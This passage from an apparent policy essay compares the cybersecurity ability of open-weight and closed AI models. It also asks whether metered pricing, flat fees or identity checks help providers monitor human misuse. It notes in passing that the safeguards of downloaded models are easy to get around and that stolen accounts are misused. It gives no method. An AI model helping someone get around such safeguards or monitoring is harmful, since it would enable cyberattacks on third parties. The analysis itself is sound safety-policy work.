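The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity, one of the main concerns behind the extra rules. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the research group Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch had put the gap in general ability at an average of four months since January 2026. A person looking for help with an attack would therefore give up more by running an open model on a private machine than a person looking for help with an essay.

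The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar figure a few months earlier by testing GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short cybersecurity tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Epoch's later figure of 6 to 7 months doesn't prove that the gap has widened again, because the two groups used different tests.

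The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that nobody controls access to a downloaded model, so nobody can suspend an account or review a suspicious session. The model's safeguards are also easier to get around. The institute warned that a shorter gap between open and frontier models gives defenders less time to prepare. So as long as open models keep catching up, monitoring the strongest models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some months but can't prevent it.

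### Whether a meter or a flat fee is safer

Metered accounts and flat subscriptions both have a payer, which gives an investigator somewhere to start. Under metered pricing, every extra attempt also costs money, which should make large-scale spam or automated hacking more expensive. That doesn't deter someone who isn't paying for the account they misuse. Anthropic's reports of stolen business credentials show that this happens, though the company hasn't said how often. In those cases, the victim is charged for the extra usage and may notice a strange bill.

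The usage limit on a flat-rate plan restricts what any one account can do, whoever controls it. The limit can be loose, since SemiAnalysis's tests showed that a subscription can cover use worth many times its fee. It matters most for misuse that needs many long sessions, such as the cyberattacks that worry Anthropic, and hardly at all for a harmful request that takes one prompt. A metered account can have a limit too, but the customer often sets it.

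People who share or resell accounts weaken both arguments, because the provider then can't be sure who is behind the use.

The best-supported argument for flat fees concerns ordinary users. When extra use costs nothing, people are encouraged to keep using a service, as AOL's members did, so providers can monitor their low-value use. Free plans have the same effect. This doesn't show that flat fees reduce misuse, since most of the use they keep visible to providers is harmless. More than half of the open-weight use on OpenRouter was role-play and storytelling. To compare flat-rate and metered pricing directly, researchers would need the rate of misuse on each kind of plan among customers using the same models, and only the providers have those figures.

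Identity checks involve a similar trade-off. Requiring a verified name for every chat would make it easier to investigate misuse, but it would turn away people who value their privacy or lack identity documents, and some of them would use an open model instead. Checking identity only for access to the most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic does by vetting Mythos's users, affects far fewer people.

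A provider can charge by the token and still monitor customers whose credits run out if it then offers them a weaker model for free. In the example with 30 lost units, suppose 10 move to the weaker model and 20 disappear. The provider then monitors 60 of 80 units, or 75%, and unmonitored use stays at 20. ChatGPT's free plan can serve as this kind of fallback, but GitHub's Copilot no longer has one.
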